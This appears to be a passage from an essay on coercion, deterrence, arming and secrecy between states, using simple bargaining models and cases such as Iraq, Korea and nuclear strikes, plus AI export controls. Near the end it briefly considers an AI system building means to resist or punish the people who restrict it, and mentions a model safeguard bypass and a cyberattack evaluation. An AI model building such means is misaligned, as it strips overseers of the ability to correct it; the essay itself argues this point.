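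The estimates of American power are also sensitive to *σ*, and most of that power would disappear if buyers could switch between financial providers more easily, with an elasticity of 3 or more. The broad categories may understate China's power, since it could control nearly all of a narrow input such as a rare earth while supplying a modest share of goods overall.

### How unequal the parties are

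A target may not be able to rely on the challenger's own losses to deter a break in trade, because one side would often lose far more than the other. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates the end of trade between each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies and compares the two sides' losses as shares of their own economic activity. In the median pair, one side loses more than four times as much as the other. The ratio is at least ten in nearly three pairs in ten, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced.

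Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. The United States has the advantage over all 79 of its partners, including China, and China has the advantage over all of its partners except the United States. Trade deficits have almost no bearing on which side has the advantage. It comes mostly from size, because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy.

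These figures describe the short run and assume that prices stay fixed and some lost trade never finds a new partner, so they show the threat at its strongest. They also measure only the ability to cause harm. Wolf (2026) points out in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* that a coercer may accept economic damage to itself for a political goal, so a target can't rely on even a balanced relationship to protect it.

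Wolf's example of Lithuania involves two very unequal parties. After Lithuania changed its policy towards Taiwan, China restricted imports of Lithuanian products and warned companies that traded with China against buying Lithuanian inputs. Some of the pressure came through third parties, so measuring only Lithuania's own trade with China would have understated its exposure. Allies can also coerce one another. Wolf counts American pressure on the European Union over Greenland as attempted blackmail.

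### Promises and certificates

The dominant country can gain by giving others less reason to leave. In the worked case, if it binds itself never to demand more than 20, no country has a reason to invest, whatever the others do. Each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, and the dominant country collects an average of 10 from each, twice what it would collect if everyone had invested. Clayton and colleagues prove a similar result in their basic model, where a binding promise to take only a small fraction of the value of access leaves both sides better off than full decoupling.

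They suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization have partly served this purpose, and that rules can benefit a dominant country even if they restrain nobody else. But the promise is hard to make binding. If the other countries stay dependent, their alternative is still worth only 40, so the dominant country could take 60. This is the commitment problem behind hold-up, and a very strong challenger's assurances are the hardest to believe.

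An unenforceable assurance may achieve little, as satellite navigation shows. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the possibility of losing access was enough to make Europe build Galileo, while Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe paid to duplicate a service that an ally already provided, though national pride and commercial hopes may also have played a part.

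If the dominant country can't make a believable promise, the others can try to coordinate their protection. Many governments already have targets for domestic production. The European Union, for instance, wants to be able to make at least 40% of the net-zero technologies it needs each year by 2030. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) proposes a way to reach such targets with less damage to trade.

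Suppose a country uses 100 units of strategic goods and wants to produce at least 80. Every imported unit requires a certificate, every exported unit creates one that the exporter can sell, and the government auctions 20 more. Imports can exceed exports by at most 20, so domestic production can't fall below 80. If a trading partner secretly subsidizes its exports, importers bid up the price of certificates until the subsidy no longer affects the target. A tariff agreement lacks this automatic correction, and its negotiators would need to know every country's production costs to set the right rates.

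In Kranz's two-country example, governments reach the production target either with certificates or by setting tariffs and subsidies independently, but all products cross a border under certificates, compared with at most half under tariffs and subsidies. The certificate scheme needs accurate trade statistics, and governments would be tempted to keep the exporters' certificate revenue, which would again stop some products from being traded.

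A target for total production can also leave a country fully dependent on imports for some products. With the target at 80, the country in the example makes 40% of the product types for both countries and imports all of the other 60%. It is protected because its partner depends on it in the same way. Kranz's general version can give more weight to critical products and reliable suppliers, and a country worried about near-total control of one input would need to use those weights.

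### Chips, cloud services and models

Governments and firms that buy AI from abroad can lose access to it, as happened in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the order was the first US export control applied to an AI model instead of to chips. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July.

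The department demanded nothing from the foreign users, so this was not coercion. It reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. But the episode showed customers that they could lose access within days, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. CEPA, a think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for other suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese models. Customers can easily look for alternatives, but they would reduce American power only by switching to them.

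Few countries could build a full replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind them. They recommend cheaper measures, such as negotiating guarantees of access, sharing computing capacity with neighbors and running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on domestic hardware.

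An open-weight model gives a country a better fallback without requiring it to give up the stronger service. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. By that measure it is usable as a fallback, though much weaker than the leading models. China could restrict later releases, but a country that already has a copy can keep running it.

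Chips are harder to diversify, because production passes through several stages and one supplier may dominate any of them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML has a unique position in the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Overall market shares can hide this kind of dependence. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same factory. A buyer therefore has to check each stage separately. Even the United States, which leads in chip design and cloud services, relies on Asian companies to make the chips and their memory.

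## Building the means to deter

A second supplier protects a buyer only against threats to withhold something. A target that fears force has to make an attack unattractive, usually by arming. The weapons improve its position once it has them, but a challenger that expects them may act before they are ready.

### Denial and punishment

In the base case, the challenger wins with probability 0.6 and suffers losses of 20 from fighting, and the target can try to change either number. Deterrence by denial lowers the challenger's chance of winning, which is mostly how a minefield deters. Deterrence by punishment raises the challenger's losses even if its attack succeeds, for example by aiming a missile at its capital. The challenger has nothing to gain from fighting once its chance of winning falls to 0.2 or its losses rise to 60.

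Partial denial helps the target more than partial punishment if the challenger controls the bargaining. Punishment raises the challenger's cost of fighting, which doesn't enter Sechser's formula for the best final demand, so raising that cost from 20 to 50 leaves the demand at 80. If the two sides split the gains from peace evenly, the same change would let the target keep 55 instead of 40.

Threats of punishment are also harder to believe than threats of denial. A target under attack has an obvious reason to defend itself, but one that has already lost gains little by bombing the winner's cities, and the challenger knows this. Still, a weak state can often hurt a strong one that it cannot stop, which explains much of the appeal of nuclear weapons.

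Suppose the target in the base case chooses denial. It can spend 10 to raise its chance of winning to 0.6, or 25 to raise it to 0.8.

| Spending | Target's chance of winning | Challenger's gain from fighting | What the target keeps if coerced | Value to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0 | 100 | 75 |

The smaller build-up saves the target 20 if the other party is coercive and nothing otherwise, so on average it only recovers its cost. The larger one does much better because it removes the threat. When the target's chance of winning is 0.8, the challenger would gain nothing by fighting, so the target can refuse any demand and keep all 100. At 0.79, the challenger would still gain 1 by fighting and could demand 41. This jump assumes that both sides know the exact odds. A challenger that overrates itself would keep making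 threats, so a real target would want some margin above 0.8.

### Showing resolve

A build-up may also show how willing the target is to fight. In 1997 Fearon distinguished two ways of sending that signal. A party sinks costs when it spends money it can't get back, for instance on a garrison. It ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it only if it later backs down, as a leader does by promising voters to defend an island.

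Suppose one kind of target values the island at 100 and would fight for it, while another values it at 40 and would not. A garrison that costs 50 and is too small to affect a battle makes sense only for the first kind. A challenger that sees the garrison can therefore conclude that it would have to fight to take the island.

The leader loses nothing by making the promise to voters if the challenger stays away, but has less room to retreat if the challenger comes anyway. The money spent on the garrison is gone in either case, so it doesn't make retreating harder. The 25 in the base case is also a sunk cost, but it would deter even a challenger that inferred nothing from it, because it changes the odds.

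### When arming brings on the attack

The value of 75 assumes that the challenger does nothing until the weapons are ready. Suppose instead that a coercive challenger notices the build-up in time with probability *v*, and takes what the old odds allow. The target then keeps only 20 and has still spent the 25. The value of the larger build-up becomes

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (20*v* + 100(1 − *v*)) − 25 = 75 − 40*v*.

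The larger build-up beats the 60 from waiting only if *v* is below 0.375. If the challenger is certain to notice (*v* = 1), the target expects only 35. The smaller build-up is worth 60 − 10*v*, so it is never better than waiting.

The target might try to pay the challenger to wait. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why this can fail even when both sides know everything about each other. To prevent an attack, the target has to offer at least what the challenger could get by fighting now, and much of that offer has to be future payments. Once the target is strong, it has no reason to make them. A single large payment would work if the target could never take it back, but a stronger state can reclaim territory and reopen contracts.

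Powell shows that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount the two sides together save by not fighting (40 in the base case). For patient parties, the limit is therefore a rise of 0.4 in the target's chance of winning, from 0.4 to 0.8. If the target stops at 0.7, the challenger can still demand 50 later, which is better than the 40 it would get by fighting now. At 0.8, the challenger loses its credible threat and can expect nothing later. A build-up large enough to free the target from demands therefore also gives the challenger a reason to fight first.

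Powell traces the danger of first-strike advantages to the same cause. A state that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which shifts the odds in the rival's favor much as a new weapon would. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war. In Fearon's $100 example, the attacker wins three times out of four. Both sides would prefer a lottery with those odds, because it would spare each of them the $20 cost of fighting, but nobody can make the loser accept the result.

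A state may also attack a rival that isn't growing, because permanent deterrence is expensive. Suppose a state spends 4 a year to deter its rival, which has a present value of 80 at 5% interest. If a war that permanently ended the threat would cost 50, including the risk of defeat, the state does better by fighting. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, explains the 2003 Iraq War by the costs of arming during the peace that preceded it.

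### Why the rising side doesn't stop earlier

A state that fears provoking an attack could build less. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state wouldn't do this to avoid war. It could easily break a promise to make concessions later, but scrapping battleships now would actually make it weaker. In Chadefaux's model, two fully informed states that bargain over military resources as well as territory never fight, however fast power would otherwise have shifted.

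States sometimes make such bargains. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a bigger economy and planned a fleet "second to none". Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their navies, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's fleet at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux suspects that most such restraint leaves no record, because states never begin programs that they expect to cause a war. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any peaceful period could count as evidence for it.

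Chadefaux also identifies conditions under which restraint fails:

- Some capabilities come all at once. A state can't reassure its rivals by building a third of its first nuclear weapon.
- Giving up arms to satisfy one neighbor may leave a state exposed to another.
- Wealth is itself a source of power, and China would probably not slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors. The problem is worse if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because it is then less willing to give up something now to keep the peace.
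- Leaders may pay heavily for restraint at home. Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi faced an assassination attempt in 1930 after signing a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians considered treason. A later leader may also abandon the agreement.

In the base case, restraint would mean stopping at 0.7. The target would then keep 50 if coerced, so the build-up would be worth 75 minus its cost. It would beat waiting only if that cost were below 15.

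### Attacking on suspicion

Restraint also reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that when military investments are fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters them and no war is needed. But when a state might finish a weapon before its rival notices, the rival may attack without firm evidence that the state is arming.

Suppose the challenger in the base case thinks there is a probability *s* that the target is secretly arming to reach 0.8. If the challenger waits, it gets 80 if the suspicion is wrong and nothing if it is right. Fighting now brings 40, so it attacks once *s* exceeds 0.5. If *s* is 0.6 and that estimate is accurate, four in ten such attacks would hit a target that wasn't arming. If the challenger had no losses from attacking now but would still lose 20 in a later fight, it would attack once *s* exceeded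 0.25. This fits Debs and Monteiro's conclusion that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

Their main case is the invasion of Iraq, which had no active nuclear weapons program in 2003. If the United States attacked because it was uncertain about Iraq's weapons, better inspections might have prevented the war. But if, as Coe argues, it attacked because guarding against Iraq was too expensive, proof that Iraq had no weapons that year would have helped less, since Iraq could have restarted its program later.

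A model by Coe and Muhammet Bas also produces mistaken preventive wars. In the model, one state can invest in nuclear weapons, and the other sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. Progress on a weapon can get the first state a better deal for giving it up, so some states may start a program as much for the deal as for the weapon. A target might likewise arm to get a better deal, which the base case leaves out, but this requires the challenger to notice the program and respond with an offer instead of an attack.

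### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear programs are a good place to look for preventive attacks, because a first weapon can shift power suddenly but takes years to build. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collects every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Its statistical tests found that such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. Another team later reran the analysis and got the same estimate for past conflict, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's database of replications. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were chosen well.

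Actual attacks were rare outside wartime. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes up to January 2012, both by Israel, against Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Most of the others were during the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1991, when the attacker was already bearing the losses of war.

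Fuhrmann and Kreps expected an attack on Iran to be less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel and Iran had already exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the attack fits the statistical finding better than the forecast.

The statistical study found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation discouraged attackers. This weakens the case for protecting an unfinished program by threatening punishment. But the cases in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* look less clear. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and then called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials worried about condemnation. The United States considered bombing Chinese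 facilities in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, but did neither, partly because of the likely military consequences. The study combined attacks with plans that leaders seriously considered, so the prospect of retaliation may still stop some governments from attacking even if it does little to stop them from drawing up plans.

Targets can also make a strike less useful, which is a form of denial. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on a single main site. Iran spread its program over many sites, so an attacker would have had to destroy several to cause a long delay. Hiding facilities can also protect them, though it has risks. In 1991 the United States missed some Iraqi facilities because it didn't know they existed.

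A successful strike may not solve the attacker's problem either. After the Osiraq raid, France refused to help Iraq rebuild, which benefited Israel. But Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attacks can push a program underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. Some governments have targeted scientists instead of buildings. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programs.

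### What nuclear weapons can achieve

A target that completes a nuclear weapon is much safer from attack, though not entirely safe. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991 but missed.

Nuclear weapons seem much less useful for making others give something up than for deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, examined more than 200 explicit compellent threats and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others, even when they had nuclear superiority. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. States with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent succeeded 16% of the time. The nuclear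 states had just ten successes, so reclassifying a few cases could change these rates noticeably.

Critics who reanalyzed the same data concluded instead that the nuclear balance between the two sides does matter. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* puts the success rate of non-nuclear states since 1945 at 16 out of 69, or about 23%, which removes most of the gap with nuclear states.

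*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) argues that both camps in the debate over nuclear coercion have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies neglect selection effects. A state that expects to give in to a nuclear opponent can avoid the crisis, so its retreat is never recorded as a successful threat. The recorded threats are then mostly against states that were prepared to resist. Any target that adjusts its plans early enough would be missing from the record in the same way, so low success rates don't show that it had nothing to fear.

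Nuclear weapons may also make a conflict indirect without ending it. Atwell and Logan (2026) find in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. A target that deters a direct attack may therefore still face a challenger that acts through others.

### The security dilemma

In the base case, the other party is coercive only half the time. A peaceful neighbor doesn't want the target's assets, but it can't be sure what the target will do with new weapons, so it may arm as well. If the other party always responds by restoring the old odds, the build-up is worth 60 − 25 = 35 to the target, and a peaceful neighbor has paid for weapons it never wanted. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make others less safe, even if nobody intends to attack.

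The standard reply, developed by the political scientist Robert Jervis in 1978, is that states can often tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A state that only wants security can then build fortifications instead of long-range bombers, which also shows its intentions. Withdrawing troops can have a similar effect. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered French forces to withdraw 10 kilometers from the German border, although the army's commander later had the order reversed. India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002, and tension eased.

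This works less well when the same equipment serves both purposes. Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful research and international inspectors monitored it. Defenses can also make a state more willing to start a war because it no longer fears retaliation, so its neighbors have some reason to worry about even a purely defensive shield.

The distinction between offensive and defensive measures also helps only with a peaceful neighbor, which a target can avoid frightening by choosing plainly defensive ones. A coercive challenger loses its leverage to a wall as surely as to a missile, so it has a reason to act before the target finishes building either. Choosing defensive measures doesn't reduce *v*, the chance that the challenger notices in time.

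The importance of a small advantage also depends on how much it changes the odds of winning. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where more territory means more military strength. If extra territory changes the odds only slightly, the states settle into a rough balance from almost any starting point. If it changes them greatly and one state starts out well ahead, that state gradually takes nearly everything. States in the second situation have far more reason to fear each other's small gains and to arm against them.

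Companies can often avoid the dilemma. A company that fears ransomware, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment, can keep offline backups. Backups threaten nobody, and if the company's fear was mistaken, it has lost only what they cost. An AI agent planning for a company should look for measures like this first. It should leave any plan to retaliate to the people who would be responsible for it, because a mistake could harm an innocent party or start a conflict.

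An AI system that expects people to restrict it has no comparable option. Any means of resisting or punishing the people who run it would reduce their ability to correct it, so they couldn't regard those means as purely defensive. If they found the system building such means, they would also have good reason to restrict it sooner.

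## Hiding strength and hiding assets

A target has good reason to arm secretly, since a challenger that notices may attack before the weapons are ready. But strength can't deter a challenger that doesn't know about it. Hiding assets can prevent a threat, because a challenger that sees little to take has less reason to make a demand.

### Two kinds of hiding in numbers

Suppose the target in the base case has spent 25 to raise its chance of winning to 0.8, but the challenger still believes it is 0.4. A coercive challenger then makes its usual demand of 80. The target refuses, because accepting would leave it with 20 and fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60. If the challenger had known the true odds, it would have made no demand and the target would have kept 100. Secrecy leaves the target 40 worse off and gains the challenger nothing, because the fight it expected to be worth 40 is worth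 0.

Suppose instead that the target stays weak but hides 70 of its assets at a cost of 15. If the challenger fights for the remaining 30, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 30 − 20 = −2, so it can't credibly threaten to fight, and the target keeps 85. If a coercive challenger finds the hidden assets, it makes its usual demand and leaves the target with 20 − 15 = 5.

| The target's choice | If the other party is not coercive | If it is coercive | Value to the target |
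|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Arms, and the challenger never learns of it | 75 | 35 | 55 |
| Arms, and the challenger learns of it once the weapons are ready | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Hides 70, and the challenger doesn't find it | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Hides 70, and a coercive challenger finds it | 85 | 5 | 45 |

A target that arms in secret and stays silent does worse than one that does nothing. Secrecy helps while the target is building, because the challenger is less likely to notice in time, but the target should then show what it has built. Hiding assets has a value of 85 − 40*d*, where *d* is the probability that a coercive challenger finds them, and is better than waiting if *d* is below 0.625.

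Hiding less would still help, but it wouldn't remove the threat. If the target left 50 visible, a fight over them would be worth 10 to the challenger and nothing to the target, so the challenger could demand all 50 and the target would keep only what it had hidden. To remove the threat, the target has to leave less than about 33 visible.

The 85 also depends on the challenger believing that the target owns only the visible 30. Suppose the challenger thinks there is a probability *h* that the target has another 70 hidden, and that it would get the 70 by winning. Fighting is then worth 42*h* − 2 to the challenger, which is positive once *h* exceeds about 0.05. A target that owned only 30 would face the same suspicion and might be attacked for assets it never had. Hiding is therefore safest when the challenger couldn't get the hidden assets by winning, for instance because they are abroad or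 only the owner can use them.

### Feigning weakness

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that a challenger's only possible response to a strong target is to leave it alone. In practice, the challenger may prepare better instead, and then showing strength has a disadvantage.

In the autumn of 1950, US-led UN forces had routed the North Korean army and had to decide whether to advance into North Korea. China threatened to intervene, but American officials saw few of the preparations they would have expected. China had not mobilized its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids, and it had not intervened when doing so would have been most effective. In late November the American command estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops.

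China had actually moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched over mountain roads and hid during the day. Any unit that had to move in daylight stood still when aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot a soldier who didn't. On 24 November the UN forces began an offensive that was meant to end the war by Christmas, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it. Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, because an open and early entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop.

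*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) models a dispute in which one side knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a final demand. The other side can accept, or refuse and then decide whether to mobilize more forces before the war. Mobilizing is worth the expense only against a strong opponent. A strong side therefore wants to seem strong while it bargains and weak once the fighting starts, but it can't do both.

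Suppose again that the two sides dispute 100 and that each would lose 20 in a war. A strong side wins with probability 0.8 against an unprepared opponent and 0.6 against a prepared one. For a weak side, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.35. The opponent loses 10 by mobilizing, but doing so raises its expected winnings from a war by 20 against a strong side and by only 5 against a weak one. It therefore mobilizes only if it thinks the chance of facing a strong side is above one in three.

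Under Slantchev's formulas, if the opponent starts out thinking that a side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a weak side demands 73 and the opponent accepts. A strong side also demands 73 half the time, and the other half it demands 90, which reveals its strength. The opponent refuses the demand for 90 one time in three and mobilizes before fighting. Both demands are worth about 73 to the strong side, so it has no reason to prefer either. A weak side that bluffed by demanding 90 could expect only 65, because it would do so badly if the opponent refused.

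With these numbers, a strong side that feigns weakness gives up part of a possible settlement to avoid the risk of war. If the losses from war are small, it may instead feign weakness to bring about a war. With losses of only 2.5 each, the modest demand falls to about 56, while fighting is worth 57.5 against a prepared opponent and 77.5 against an unprepared one. A strong side then makes the modest demand only if there is some chance that the opponent will refuse it and fight unprepared.

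In the model, feints become less common as surprise becomes more valuable. If surprise raised the strong side's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9, the opponent would have more to lose by being unprepared, so it would mobilize even if it saw only a one-in-five chance that the other side was hiding its strength. The strong side would then feign weakness a quarter of the time instead of half.

China's behavior fits the model fairly well. American air power could have destroyed the Chinese forces before they reached the battlefield, so revealing them would have put them at risk if it failed to deter the United States. But Slantchev accepts that by the time Mao decided to intervene, the United States may have been ready to continue whatever China did. In that case, China lost little by hiding its forces, and the episode is weaker evidence about whether hiding them meant giving up a real chance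 of deterrence.

The model is more useful as a warning against reading silence as weakness. A strong country may have the most to gain from showing nothing, though American officials reasoned that a serious country would have shown that it was serious. Feigning weakness also makes it harder for a side to judge its opponent's strength. Bold risks would normally suggest that the opponent is strong, but it may be taking them only because it was deceived.

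### Deciding what to reveal

Some capabilities lose more from exposure than others. An enemy that hears about a new tank still has to fight it, while one that learns about a flaw in its own software can fix it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, study capabilities of the second kind, which they call clandestine. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal one if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would struggle to respond.

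Both conditions matter in the running example. Suppose the target has a secret weapon that gives it a 0.8 chance of winning, and that revealing it lets the challenger find a remedy with probability *r*, which returns the target's chance to 0.4. Against a coercive challenger, revealing the weapon is worth 100 − 80*r* and keeping it secret is worth 60, so the target should reveal it if *r* is below 0.5. If a second weapon would keep the target's chance of winning at 0.7 even after the first had failed, revealing the first is worth 100 − 50*r*, and the target should reveal it if *r* is below 0.8.

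The main evidence comes from the American search for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which Long describes in the podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021). In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, which gave it a warning of war that few other sources could provide. It also thought the Soviet Union could fix the weakness fairly easily, so it kept the ability secret. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, then revealed it to Moscow. The Soviet navy developed longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them.

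By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability, and admirals discussed it openly before Congress. They had become confident that Soviet shipyards couldn't build truly quiet submarines even if they knew what was wrong. According to Long, one former policymaker said the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

Green and Long's two conditions predict the change from secrecy to openness. It is harder to tell how much each disclosure affected the Soviet Union. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that the Soviet navy had long preferred defense, so it might have used longer-range missiles to stay near home even without Walker. Evidence from other countries is also hard to collect. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that most states conceal or exaggerate their military power, which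 makes the historical record uneven.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives further Cold War examples. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a program called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including control of nuclear forces. It seems to have kept the program secret because the Soviets could easily have fixed the weakness. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released recordings of Soviet air defense radio that showed Moscow had lied about the attack. The United States had other sources, and the Soviets would have found it hard to change their procedures.

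A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, but apparently fed Soviet spies false technical details. As of 1988, the CIA had found no sign of a Soviet countermeasure. It is uncertain how much the deception contributed to this, because much of the account comes from people involved in it, and Soviet engineers might have failed to find a countermeasure anyway.

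The value of disclosing a hidden capability also depends on timing. In a war, a state uses the capability. In a crisis, revealing it may make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair the weakness and return two years later. Long therefore thinks disclosure is most valuable in peacetime, when a state can turn it into lasting political gains. A target that waits for the demand before disclosing may gain only a short delay.

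*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) also warns that silence can be dangerous, because rivals who don't know about American secret weapons may feel confident enough to use force. It suggests weighing how quickly a rival could respond, how much the response would cost, and how soon the state could take its own next step. A state that will soon have something better loses less by revealing what it has now.

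Mahnken also proposes hinting at weapons that don't exist and revealing failed projects so that rivals spend money countering them. But rivals know that a weak state gains from seeming strong, so they may not believe a claim they can't check. A state caught bluffing may also find it harder to persuade them when it really is strong.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the side keeping the secret. Holmes points out that forces that never practice with a weapon may use it badly. Green and Long add that planners may not know what their own side has. In some classified war games, the players must trust that a secret capability exists and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust".

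In *Correspondence*, a published reply, Allison and Herzog (2020) warn that disclosing a capability could spread the technology. A rival that can't counter the capability may still be able to copy it, and so might other states that the disclosure wasn't meant for. This risk remains even if countermeasures take a long time to find. It is probably greatest when private companies develop the technology and store it as digital files.

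### Inspections that reveal too much

A state with no forbidden weapons may still refuse inspections, because inspectors can learn more than whether it is arming. Suppose a challenger and a target dispute something worth 100, and war would do the target damage worth 20. The target has no forbidden weapons and a 0.8 chance of winning, but inspectors would discover where its defenses are weak and reduce that chance to 0.6. The challenger could then demand 60 and leave the target with 40. The target therefore refuses inspections even if that leads to war, because it would expect 60 from fighting with its secrets intact.

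An arms control agreement has to let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would gain by attacking or arming. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however much the state could gain by cheating. The obstacle is that the inspecting side can't credibly promise not to exploit what else it learns.

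Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections. The United States was trying to bring about Saddam Hussein's overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. To prove that the programs had ended, Iraq would have had to open Saddam's palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took this obstruction as a sign of guilt.

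This helps explain the uncertainty that Debs and Monteiro blame for the 2003 invasion. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States could also have helped it remove Saddam. American suspicion wasn't necessarily unreasonable, since Iraq had hidden much of its biological weapons program for years after the 1991 Gulf War and planned to resume its weapons programs once sanctions ended.

The trade-off can also explain which weapons states agree to limit. The naval treaties between the world wars covered large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Aircraft and armies were different, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors could check whether it had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise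 to defend it.

Better ways of checking can sometimes solve the problem. Satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without on-site inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles used narrower checks. At one factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing its design.

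The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Governments had other reasons to arm, so the trade-off didn't cause all of that spending, but the figure suggests that secrecy is expensive for states that would have preferred to spend less. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier between open societies, and where both sides trust a third party to inspect and report only whether a state has complied. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can also make arms control possible.

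### Secrecy about AI progress

A state or company that develops AI has both strength and assets to hide. Its models' abilities are a source of strength, while the model weights, data and training methods are assets that others may want to steal. It can often publish test results or demonstrate a model while keeping the weights and methods secret. The United States revealed stealth technology in a similar way, and the approach has the same weakness in both cases. Rivals learn from a convincing demonstration that a result is possible, and the demonstration may help them decide what to copy.

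How much to reveal also depends on what a rival could do with the information. If an AI system finds a flaw in a rival's software, announcing the flaw lets the rival fix it. An ability to keep finding new flaws is harder to counter, because fixing one flaw doesn't remove the ability. A government that wants to deter attacks could therefore demonstrate the general ability on its own systems and keep particular flaws secret. But a rival that can't repair its systems quickly may respond by building the same ability or by acting before it falls further behind.

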